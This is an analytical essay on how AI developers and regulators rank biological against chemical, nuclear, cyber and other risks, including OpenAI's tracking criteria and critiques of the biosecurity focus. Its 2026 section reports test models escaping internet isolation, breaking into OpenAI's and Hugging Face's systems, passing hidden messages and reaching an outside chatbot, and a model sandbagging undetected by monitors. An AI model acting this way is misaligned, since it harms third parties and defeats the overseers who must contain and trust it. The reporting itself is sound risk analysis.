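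Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer worried more about skilled attackers than novices. When Google and Anthropic had experts test Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the models generally sped up people who knew the field but could mislead novices by agreeing with bad ideas, leaving out detail and judging strategy poorly. Chan and colleagues add that states would gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, but that even a modest gain could matter more when a state already has specialists and laboratories.

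The division between chat models and design tools is also weakening, and much of the earlier reassurance depended on it. An AI agent uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, running other software as it goes, so it could operate a design tool for someone who doesn't understand the tool. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body, warns that an agent combined with a design tool may have abilities that developers miss when they test each separately.

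Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested the first stages of this for RAND with seven leading models. Many of the models scored around 80% when asked which tool performs a given function, but all did worse when the question was part of a realistic scenario. The agents could run two real tools on simple tasks, though most did so inconsistently, often because they mishandled data or made errors while working alone. Giving them more biological detail didn't reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to know.

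These tasks were elementary, far from designing a working pathogen, and were done entirely on computers. The closed models also frequently refused, particularly when a task involved viral proteins, so safeguards often stopped them before a lack of ability did.

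## How biology compares with chemical, nuclear and cyber risks

If a model that could help someone start a pandemic could also help with equally severe harms, biology might not need its own rules. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) contains one of the most explicit published tests for choosing among such harms. It has three "tracked categories": biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI tests for these capabilities before each major release and prepares safeguards before a model needs them. It has dropped persuasion from the framework.

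### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates is:

- plausible, meaning that somebody can trace a path from frontier AI to severe harm;
- measurable, meaning that OpenAI can find or build tests that closely track the potential for that harm;
- severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage;
- net new, meaning that the same actor could not have done it at that scale or cost with the tools of about 2021;
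- instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel the harm at once, or that no feasible measure can put it right.

The severity threshold is high enough that the attacks of 11 September 2001 would meet it, but Aum Shinrikyo's attack on the Tokyo subway and the NotPetya malware would not. American officials estimated that NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, cost about $10 billion, a tenth or less of what the definition requires. A category of risk can still qualify without any precedent, because the criterion is based on what could plausibly happen.

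OpenAI has some protections against harms outside its tracked categories. For instance, it trains its models to refuse help with nuclear weapons. For tracked categories, it also regularly tests models against fixed thresholds. OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework sets a much lower threshold for harm than the company's older document, close to that of California's SB 53, which starts at just over 50 deaths. A nerve gas attack that killed 300 people would meet the new threshold, but it would not count as severe harm under the older document unless it also gravely injured a great many others.

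### The EU's criteria

The EU's Code of Practice starts from the AI Act's definition of a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread widely through products built on those models. An appendix lists features that count towards calling a risk systemic. The risk may grow with a model's abilities or its number of users. It may also move faster than people can respond, set off further harms, be hard or impossible to reverse, or allow a few people to do disproportionate damage.

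A risk doesn't need every one of these features. Companies that sign the code must always assess four systemic risks, including CBRN and manipulation, and must also look for others themselves.

Deliberate release of a contagious agent has nearly all of the features on the European code's list. A large cyberattack has most of them, though people can usually repair the damage. The code weighs irreversibility and speed alongside other factors, whereas OpenAI excludes any risk that is neither immediate nor irremediable. Under the code, a risk also doesn't have to be measurable to be taken seriously. Manipulation fits much more easily under the code than under OpenAI's criteria, because it works slowly and nobody has a good way to measure it.

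### Whether the framework is still in force

OpenAI has promised to rewrite its framework but does not appear to have replaced it by the end of November 2026. Its second document, published in May, still called the framework "the foundation" of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework because it needed a broader approach. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* described the rewrite as under way and noted that much of the framework dates from 2023.

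In September OpenAI was still classifying models by the April 2025 thresholds. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from the end of that month, mentions a framework for training practices that the company was still working on. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, explains how OpenAI protects its models from training to release.

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. It had not done so when a model reached that level in September 2026, and it classified the model under the old text.

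### Six risks against the five criteria

OpenAI publishes its overall decision on each category, but not a mark for each criterion. Several of the entries below are open to argument.

| Risk | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Instantaneous or irremediable | OpenAI's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Yes | Partly | Yes, possibly millions of deaths | Unproven for novices | Irremediable | Tracked |
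| Chemical | Yes | Partly | Borderline | Doubtful | Instantaneous | Tracked with biology |
| Nuclear and radiological | Weakly | Not without classified information | Nuclear yes, radiological doubtful | Doubtful | Instantaneous | Research only |
| Cyber | Yes | Yes | Yes, mainly economic | Yes | Instantaneous, mostly repairable | Tracked |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | Partly | Only through other harms | Yes | Possibly irremediable | Tracked |
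| Manipulation | Disputed | Partly | Not by OpenAI's definition | Unclear | Usually neither | Dropped |

Biological risk most clearly meets the severity criterion. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that could enable an expert to develop a new threat comparable to the agents that American health authorities rank as most dangerous. OpenAI warns that such an agent could kill millions of people, with "few available societal safeguards". The harm is irremediable but not instantaneous, because an epidemic takes weeks or months to grow.

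Attempts to measure biological risk have only partly succeeded. OpenAI's tests cover every stage from the first idea to release, including laboratory troubleshooting, but they mostly measure what a model knows. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, that knowledge gave novices no clear overall advantage. This result is also the main reason to doubt that the threat from novices is net new.

**Chemical.** A nerve agent doesn't multiply, and it eventually disperses or breaks down. Chemical harm is therefore local, though it can still be very large. A leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal killed thousands of people in 1984, and an Iraqi chemical attack on the town of Halabja killed thousands more in 1988. But harm on that scale took some 40 tonnes of gas at Bhopal and an air force at Halabja.

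A chemical attack by a small group is a borderline case under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. It is also doubtful that the threat is net new, because Aum Shinrikyo made sarin without AI. But the sect had trained chemists, so its example is weak evidence of what a novice could do alone.

OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical weapons but tests biology ahead of chemistry, citing the "higher potential severity" of biological threats. It then uses the biology results to judge whether a model has reached High or Critical for the combined category. The *Frontier Governance Framework* keeps the same priority. OpenAI is right that biological threats are potentially more severe, and this justifies testing biology first. It doesn't justify using biology tests in place of chemistry tests, because a model might be much better at chemistry than at virology.

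**Nuclear and radiological.** A nuclear weapon could kill more people at once than any other weapon compared here, but it requires highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments guard and inspectors track. OpenAI adds that building one takes specialised equipment and that much of the necessary knowledge is classified. Radiological weapons are easier to make but would kill far fewer people.

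Nuclear materials are hard to get, which limits how much a model's advice can help an attacker. Suppose a group has a 1 in 10,000 chance of obtaining enough uranium or plutonium. Even with a perfect design and flawless instructions from a model, its chance of building a bomb could not exceed 1 in 10,000. Biological materials are easier to buy, so lack of skill is a larger part of the obstacle.

Radioactive material for a "dirty bomb" is easier to find, because hospitals and factories use it, but such a bomb would probably kill few people. In 1987, scavengers in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine. The caesium inside killed four people and contaminated about 200 others, and the clean-up was long and expensive.

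OpenAI made nuclear and radiological risks a research category in 2025, mainly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons without access to classified information. It did not claim that these risks were less severe.

Cyber risk is the easiest of the six to measure. Testers can let a model attack a real program in a closed environment and see whether it gets in, while tests of biological risk have to rely on questions and harmless substitutes. AI creates a new cyber threat because a model can work without a skilled person guiding each step, and one operator can run many copies.

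Cyber risks differ from biological ones in two ways. A company that learns of a software flaw can usually fix it, and defenders need the same skills as attackers, because protecting a program means finding its flaws and often proving that an attacker could exploit them. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes the present as "a defender's window", in which AI may briefly give defenders the advantage if they get to use it widely enough.

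Defenders need hazardous information far less in biology than in cybersecurity. Public health officials rarely need to make a pathogen more dangerous to protect people from it, although vaccine researchers sometimes need sensitive information. A developer that blocks hazardous questions about viruses therefore inconveniences a small number of specialists, while blocking questions about software flaws would obstruct a whole profession that keeps other people safe. OpenAI has responded to this problem by offering trusted access to vetted cyber defenders.

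OpenAI's framework requires protection against malicious users at the High level in both biology and cyber. For cyber, it also requires protection against the model itself when the company uses it internally at large scale. OpenAI reasons that a model good enough at hacking and able to act alone for long enough might get around the systems that monitor it.

For AI self-improvement, OpenAI sets the High level at a model that helps each of the company's researchers as much as a very capable mid-career engineer would. The Critical level is fully automated AI research. One sign would be a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

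AI self-improvement is a severe risk only because of the other harms it could lead to. Faster research could produce new abilities, including biological ones, before anyone had tested for them or built safeguards. The damage may be impossible to remedy if people lose control of the resulting systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that the whole industry limit how far AI may surpass human abilities until developers can show that their safeguards are sufficient. The first such limit would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor what a model does.

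**Manipulation.** OpenAI's original 2023 framework included persuasion as a risk category. It rated a model Critical if the model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI removed the category in 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm and that much of the remedy had to come from society as a whole. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) put the removal in its headline.

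In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepted that society has to respond to persuasive AI, but not that this excuses OpenAI from tracking it. His point is a good one, because defence against pandemics also depends mostly on society, and OpenAI still tracks biological risk. The company has since had to bring persuasion back for legal reasons. Its May 2026 document includes harmful manipulation, but describes the approach as "exploratory" and relies more on monitoring after release than on testing beforehand.

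### How the criteria shape the list

Requiring a risk to be measurable is practical, because a developer can't set a threshold for an ability it can't test. But the requirement favours subjects that already have tests. Biology has question sets, expert scores for comparison, and a few laboratory trials, in part because funders and research groups worried early about pandemics. Little of this exists for nuclear weapons outside government. When a company can't examine a danger because it lacks access to information, the public can't infer from this how large the danger is.

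OpenAI partly allows for this by placing untested risks in a research category, where it can develop tests and promote a risk later. But outsiders can't easily tell how hard OpenAI is working on those tests, and nuclear risk was still in that category a year after OpenAI moved it there.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* quotes OpenAI's aim of focusing on "severe, novel, and irreversible harm", but the criterion of instantaneous or irremediable harm also covers harm that is immediate and entirely reversible. Cyber risks qualify this way. A worm that shut down half the world's hospitals for a day would count, even if every computer worked again the next morning.

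The criterion covers harm that is either sudden or irremediable, which excludes only harms that are both gradual and repairable, such as manipulation. Explosions, shootings and power cuts all meet it, so it does little to separate one kind of attack from another. Requiring both conditions would not help, because it would exclude pandemics, which are hard to reverse but slow to build up. Requiring only irremediable harm would keep biology and probably remove most cyberattacks, unless they killed people.

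OpenAI measures new models against a fixed 2021 baseline. If it compared each model only with the one before it, every step might look too small to count, even when the steps added up to a great deal. The fixed baseline also means that help anyone can now get from a free, downloadable model still counts as new. A separate clause partly addresses this problem. It lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another company releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, judges that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the other company.

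None of the criteria covers how likely the harm is. A risk counts as plausible if someone can describe how it would happen, whether the chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in a million. The criteria can therefore be used to choose which risks belong on a list, but not to rank them. OpenAI puts biology ahead of chemistry on severity alone. If an attack with a contagious agent would kill a million people and a chemical attack would kill a thousand, the chemical attack would have to be a thousand times as likely to have the same expected toll. It may well not be that much more likely, but OpenAI's priority depends on how the likelihoods compare, and it has not published that comparison.

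### What happened in 2026

OpenAI warned about biology before cybersecurity. In June 2025 it announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology, and it did not treat a model as High in cybersecurity until February 2026. At the Critical level, the cybersecurity warning came first. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached Critical in cybersecurity.

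OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that, in expert-led assessments, GPT-6 Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer. In another test, the model went from an ordinary user account to complete control of an operating system. In a third, it found and used two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI began reporting to the software's maintainers. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, but at first limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

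By then, AI agents had broken into real systems without being told to. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models and had turned down some safeguards to see their full ability. The models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research network. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had instructed them to attack it.

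日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that a research model OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible. Agents that were supposed to be separate from one another left messages in an internal service for storing software components and used the same service to reach the internet. Free Press Journal reports that Anthropic then looked for similar cases and found that its own models had breached real systems during tests.

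In a later, smaller incident on 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. OpenAI halted the training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

In the July intrusion, a test of a dangerous cyber ability became a real use of it. Cyber tests closely resemble real attacks, which makes the ability easy to measure but also means the tests themselves can do harm. Biology tests have no close equivalent to this risk, because a model can't release a pathogen by answering questions about one.

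These events count against treating biology as the most urgent of all the risks from AI. Cyber was the first field in which OpenAI's models reached the highest level of the company's framework, and the first in which they caused unauthorised harm that the company had to clean up. There is no comparably strong evidence for biology. The events don't count against testing biology before chemistry, since they involved neither field.

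None of the intrusions, however, came anywhere near causing thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI could halt its agents, close the gaps and rebuild the network. According to 日本時事新聞, the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. No health agency can stop a virus this way, though OpenAI couldn't stop a stolen copy of the model either.

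Biological and cyber risks are also connected. Most protection against biological misuse of a closed model depends on the developer controlling it by filtering answers, watching accounts and guarding the weights. A model that can break into well-protected systems threatens all of those measures. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a model able to bypass its technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to track every other risk. A cybersecurity failure could therefore cause a biosecurity failure, while the reverse is hard to imagine.

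The evidence from Astra is mixed on whether such control will last. In tests that imitated the July evaluation, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model that doesn't fail in tests may still be unreliable elsewhere. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing.

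Others besides OpenAI see more pressing dangers than biology. World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from a Chinese-led body with contributors from several countries, names crime and misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems as the most pressing risks because they have already done harm. It puts catastrophic risks in a separate group because nobody understands well what would trigger them. Even so, it recommends testing models for dangerous abilities before release, and setting thresholds in advance, wherever the damage could be widespread and hard to reverse. That advice fits biology well, whether or not a biological attack is the most likely disaster.

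### Lone actors and pandemic viruses

Other critics object mainly to how narrow the attention to biology is. In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, a February commentary carried by *Time* and RAND, Hersman and Nelson (2026) argue that companies and their advisers concentrate on a single scenario, in which a lone terrorist uses AI to make a pandemic virus. They think that this leaves too little scrutiny for states and organised groups, and for chemical weapons, explosives and biological agents that don't spread between people.

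Proponents of separate tests for each risk argue that a model's success or failure with a virus is a poor guide to what it can do in other areas. Making sarin involves entirely different steps from producing a virus, so a model's virology score is weak evidence of whether it could help with sarin. Proponents also point out that some companies publish results on pandemics but none on chemical or explosive attacks.

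OpenAI's documents support much of this. The company uses biology tests as its indicator for chemistry. Its High threshold covers help to novices, and the risk it associates with that threshold is attacks by "non-state actors". The Critical threshold covers experts, but the framework has no threshold for help to a state weapons programme. Anthropic's five cases, some with suspected state ties, suggest that Hersman and Nelson were right to worry about this gap.

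The claim that somebody who uses AI to plan a chemical or explosive attack today "may be rehearsing for a biological attack tomorrow" is less persuasive. It comes without an example, and Aum Shinrikyo moved in the opposite direction, from biology to nerve gas. A developer might also reasonably treat explosives differently from chemical weapons. Bombs kill far more people in ordinary terrorism than disease agents do, but a single bomb rarely kills thousands, and instructions for making one were available long before AI. Ordinary refusals may be enough for explosives, whereas a chemical attack is close enough to OpenAI's definition of severe harm to deserve a direct test.

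Hersman and Nelson also explain why companies might be testing the wrong things. Governments hold classified intelligence about who wants such weapons, and companies hold the records of what users ask, so neither has all the relevant information. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearance could work with both. This would help most with nuclear and state threats, where OpenAI concedes that it can't study the problem fully by itself. It would also let governments see private conversations, a drawback they don't discuss.

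### Military uses

The AI Now Institute, an American research group often critical of the industry, thinks debate about the dual use of AI has focused on hypothetical help with CBRN weapons, which hides the risks of existing military uses. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker point out that armed forces already use AI for surveillance and for choosing targets, where errors can kill civilians. They add that commercial models learn from personal data, which an adversary could exploit to identify and track people.

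OpenAI's criteria don't obviously exclude military uses. A system that picks the wrong targets could plausibly kill large numbers of people, and the harm would be immediate and permanent. Such uses are not on the list because the framework covers only malicious users and models that act against their developer's wishes, and an army that uses a model as its contract allows is neither.

It is hard to show that attention to CBRN risks causes policymakers to leave out military AI. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, largely because national security remains the responsibility of member states. The World Internet Conference acknowledges in its report that military AI brings serious risks but leaves it out of scope, even though most of the report is about risks other than CBRN. Governments would have reasons to keep military systems out of civilian rules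 even if nobody had ever worried about biological misuse of AI.

The criticism still points to a limit in how developers define severe risk. Their lists cover harms that could occur when customers break a company's rules or models disobey its instructions. Biological misuse fits this definition easily, because no customer will openly defend making a plague. Rules about targeting would be harder to adopt, because they would require developers to refuse work from governments that are also regulators and, increasingly, clients.

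## Whether the focus on biology rests on fear

That a rule against making a plague is easy to adopt says nothing about the size of the danger. Critics have offered four explanations for biology's prominence in AI policy that have little to do with how dangerous it is:

- People overweight harms that horrify them.
- A small circle of funders and the people they pay set the agenda.
- Researchers and politicians passed on alarming claims that nobody had tested.
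- AI companies profit from the warnings.

Any of these four could be partly true. A briefing at the White House in 2023 is a good test case because critics can read all of them into it.

### Test tubes at the White House

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, brought a box of a dozen test tubes to the briefing to show officials how AI might teach people to make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the tubes held ingredients that could cause the next pandemic "if assembled correctly", and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande led Gryphon Scientific, the contractor involved in most of the early comparisons between chatbots and the internet.

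The briefing showed that a 2023 chatbot would discuss the subject in some detail, that an expert took its answers seriously, and that someone with his background could collect the ingredients. It showed nothing about novices, since Casagrande was an expert, and it didn't show that the chatbot made a difference, because nobody checked what he could have found in a library. The phrase "if assembled correctly" also covers all the laboratory work, which is where nearly everyone failed in Hong and colleagues' later trial. Casagrande could hardly have gone further, since finishing the demonstration would have meant making the weapon. Public demonstrations in this field will always stop short of proof, for good reasons, but that still leaves part of the claim unproven.

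Later accounts tended to drop the caveats. *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) names the chatbot as Claude and says the "stunt confirmed" that anyone online can now conceivably create a weapon of mass destruction. A February 2026 commentary on RAND's website treats the box as a sign of how rapidly AI "had collapsed the barriers" to making such weapons. All three accounts describe the same briefing and none adds an experiment to it, though a reader who came across them all might count them as three pieces of evidence.

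### Dread and the neglect of probability

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed studies in which people rated dozens of hazards on traits such as whether exposure is voluntary and how many people one accident could kill. The traits fell into two main groups. One, which Slovic called "dread", combines lack of control, fatal consequences and the potential for catastrophe, and the other covers being new, invisible or slow to show effects. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier the public thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. Experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths much more closely. In one comparison of 30 activities and technologies, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while experts ranked it twentieth.

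An engineered virus would score high on both of Slovic's factors. People might therefore fear it more than its expected death toll warrants.

Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) adds that strong emotion makes people focus on how bad an outcome is and forget how unlikely it is. He draws on an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a loss.

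| Loss | Median price to avoid a 1% chance | Median price to avoid a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $1 | $18 |
| A painful electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The probability rose 99-fold in both rows. The price of avoiding the money loss rose 18-fold, but the price of avoiding the shock rose by less than half.

Parts of the AI debate look like this. OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk leave out how likely it is, and Casagrande's box drew attention to an outcome without any estimate of its likelihood. Olvera asks why people in biosecurity underplay the factors that make successful attacks so rare. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, mocks what he calls the usual mantra, that everyone will die of a home-grown virus because nobody governs AI.

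Slovic, however, thought that lay people often lacked information but had a richer idea of risk than experts did, and that it reflected legitimate concerns. Some hazards really can cause catastrophes. For a heavy-tailed risk, deaths in an average year are a poor guide to the danger, so the public's instinct may be more useful here than the experts' measure.

Dread also fails to predict some of what developers and governments have done. A radioactive "dirty bomb" is a very frightening weapon, but OpenAI moved radiological risk off its main list. Washington's response to biological risk may well have been irrational, but it wasn't a steady overreaction, because concern fell sharply within a few years of a pandemic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), carrying a *Washington Post* story, reports that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Joe Biden's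 term. According to the same story, the Trump administration cut the team early in its second term and is now trying to strengthen safeguards again. The Jerusalem Post, summarising the story, adds that at times nobody at the White House worked solely on biosecurity.

Specialists seem to take probability into account. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, their median estimate of the yearly risk rose fivefold when they assumed that AI matched expert virologists, and fell most of the way back when they also assumed safeguards. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the first question to ask about terrorism is why there is so little of it. Anthropic places AI and biological risk "firmly in the category of low-probability/high-impact scenarios". Psychology explains why a box of test tubes impressed its audience, but it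 is a much poorer explanation of why people who study the subject full time remain worried.

### Funders and friends

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons at King's College London, asked in a 2019 article whether "splashy philanthropy" would make the biosecurity field focus on the wrong risks. She meant Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna largely finance. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and often gives great weight to extreme risks. Lentzos feared that one very large donor in a small field would draw researchers away from more probable dangers and towards extremely unlikely catastrophes.

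In 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through another organisation, for fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. It later reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had helped to draft Biden's executive order on AI. That order set a separate reporting threshold for biological models.

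The field is close-knit. The host of the podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, began an interview with the biosecurity specialist Richard Moulange by disclosing that his wife was Moulange's colleague and had co-written some of the papers they would discuss. Such ties are common in small fields and don't mean that anyone's work is wrong, but they make it awkward to tell a friend that his paper is weak.

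Funders can choose which questions researchers study without determining what they find. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 forum post, accuses Open Philanthropy of paying for research "that is always going to give the same result". Later studies count against this. In 2024, RAND reported that chatbots gave no significant benefit in its planning exercise. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum, together with Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics. That appears to be the trial Hong and colleagues reported, and they published the result even though it made the sponsors' own warnings look weaker.

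The charge is more convincing when applied to the choice of research questions. Hersman and Nelson complain that researchers study lone virus-makers far more than states or chemical weapons, a pattern one would expect if a funder cared mostly about pandemics. But people inside the network, including Moulange, make a similar complaint. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of his interview, he argues that the field has concentrated on the wrong threat actors and invested too little in defensive technology.

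### Claims that cite one another

According to *Propaganda or Science*, anyone who wants to ban open models because of biological weapons should show that a model provides information people can't easily get elsewhere (the post calls this the principle of substitution). They should also show that lacking this information is a significant obstacle to making the weapon (the blocker principle). Casagrande's briefing meets neither requirement.

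The post then takes a policy paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which argued that some models would be too dangerous to publish, and follows up all the citations on biological risk that its author could find. Several turn out to support much less than the paper implied:

- OpenAI's document on GPT-4 described the model re-engineering compounds that anyone could already look up online.
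- Anthropic reported that experts had spent more than 150 hours probing its models, and concluded that the models could speed up a bad actor, but it published no data and thought the effect "likely small today".
- Another paper speculated that a chatbot might have helped Aum Shinrikyo's chief scientist, then left open whether chatbots teach such things any better than search engines do.

Most of what remained, the post argues, rested on the student exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had no comparison group.

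The post is right about the citations, but its blocker principle needs qualifying. In the post's example, missing knowledge makes up 0.1% of the difficulty, so a chatbot can remove only that 0.1%. However, an attack's overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If a group has a 50% chance of getting the information right and a 0.1% chance of succeeding in the laboratory, perfect information doubles its overall chance, even though the laboratory is by far the harder step. Removing a small obstacle can therefore make a large relative difference. The post's practical point may still hold, because the overall chance rises only from 0.05% to 0.1%.

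Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, traced the same student exercise from the classroom to government. *Science* ran a news story about it in 2023, and many other reports followed. Before the AI safety summit that November, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, warned that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The leaders who attended repeated the concern in their declaration, and Biden's order included a plan to investigate it. This sequence suggests that the exercise may have influenced both governments, but it doesn't prove that Sunak or Biden relied on the students. Their intelligence agencies and biodefence staff could have raised the subject anyway.

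Lentzos and colleagues described the risk in 2024 as "hypothetical". They argue that skill is a greater barrier than materials, because living organisms evolve and behave unpredictably, so making a weapon from them takes a lot of trial and error. If the work were easy, more states and terrorist groups would have succeeded at it. University of Cambridge researchers similarly argue that many assessments examine the design stage closely, although projects get stuck at testing in the physical world.

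Lentzos had said much of this before. In 2014 she, Catherine Jefferson and Claire Marris published a paper on the "myths" of synthetic biology, the engineering of living things from made-to-order DNA. They disputed three beliefs that policymakers held at the time: that the new field was removing the need for skill, that cheap DNA would put weapons within terrorists' reach, and that terrorists wanted biological weapons capable of mass casualties. Much of the present debate about AI resembles the 2014 debate about synthetic biology.

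The press still overstates the evidence. *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "The day AI gives birth to a biological weapon"), an article in the Japanese edition of MIT Technology Review, has a headline about AI generating 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours. Researchers did this by running a drug-discovery model in reverse. The molecules were candidate chemical weapons, not biological ones, and existed only on a computer. According to the article's summary, quite a few scientists think current measures are enough.

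The charge is largely correct for 2023. In the discussion that followed the forum post, one of the teams it criticized agreed that its paper could not show that the models of the time raised the risk, because it had not compared them with a search engine. The team stood by its concern about future models. Researchers have since run such comparisons. The results were mixed, but they are the kind of evidence the critics had asked for.

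The historical argument of Lentzos and colleagues also has a gap, because past failures show how hard the work was without AI but not whether AI makes it easier. The US State Department's arms control bureau sponsored their article, but that doesn't refute it, just as Open Philanthropy's funding doesn't refute RAND's work.

Two years later, the same journal published a reply of sorts. *Newly created viruses are a warning* (Guerra, 2026) calls for layered defences before the capability becomes "undeniably advanced—or worse, demonstrably effective". Guerra is right that certainty may come only with an attack. But someone who asks for action before proof should say what would count as evidence against the danger. Otherwise, no result could show that the precautions are unnecessary.

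### Who gains from a warning

A company that warns that its product could help kill millions also advertises how capable the product is. War on the Rocks reports that some readers took warnings from AI companies' own staff as a hoax or "marketing stunt". In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of lobbying for rules that would shut out open models. If the law treats published weights as a danger, companies that sell access to closed models lose their cheapest competitors. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was publishing its weights.

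More recently, critics have been able to point to Anthropic's planned share sale. An opinion article in Common Dreams reports that the company is preparing to raise more than $100 billion from the public, and that its draft prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning is weak evidence of advertising. Companies that sell shares have to disclose serious risks, and investors can sue over what they leave out, so lawyers tend to include everything. The article takes the warning at face value and objects that Anthropic may sell shares before any public authority can assess the danger.

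The commercial explanation also fits poorly with what companies do. Filters that block biology questions annoy paying customers, and a worrying test result commits the developer to costly safeguards. Anthropic points out that every safety framework from a leading AI laboratory mentions biological risk, including the one Meta wrote while it was still giving its models away. Meta would have had little reason to join an effort against open models.

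The motive is still real. A company's statement that its model is dangerous is weak evidence until outsiders can check it, and Anthropic has not shared the marking scheme for its most worrying trial.

### What a belief's origin can show

Even if Casagrande had been terrified, had been paid by a foundation with a fixed idea, and had hoped to win contracts, the chatbot's recipe would have been no more or less accurate. Anyone who uses one of the four versions of the charge to conclude that the risk is small commits the genetic fallacy, which is rejecting a belief because of where it came from.

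A claim's origins also affect how much weight other people's agreement deserves. Suppose someone gives a claim a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and five experts then endorse it. Each expert is three times as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false. If the experts reached their views independently, their endorsements multiply the odds by three five times, to 243 to 9, or a probability of about 96%. If four of them are repeating the first, the endorsements multiply the odds by three only once, to 3 to 9, or a probability of 25%.

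A warning is even weaker evidence when it comes from an organisation that would probably have given it anyway. Suppose an organisation would raise the alarm 95% of the time if the danger were real and 90% of the time if it were not. Someone who thought the danger 10% likely should, after hearing the alarm, think it about 10.5% likely. A reassuring report from the same organisation is twice as likely if there is no danger (10% against 5%), so it should lower that person's estimate to about 5%. This is why the disappointing trial results from RAND and from the companies' own study deserve more weight than another warning would have had.

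The same reasoning applies to people who would rather play down the danger. After Anthropic published its five cases, Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* noted that people with security or public health backgrounds tended to be alarmed, while academics tended to make light of the cases. One academic called the work basic research. In *Anthropic report*, Gounder (2026), a physician, says she is "very, very worried" and objects that no legal guardrails exist. Each group responded roughly as its profession would suggest, so neither response is much evidence about the danger.

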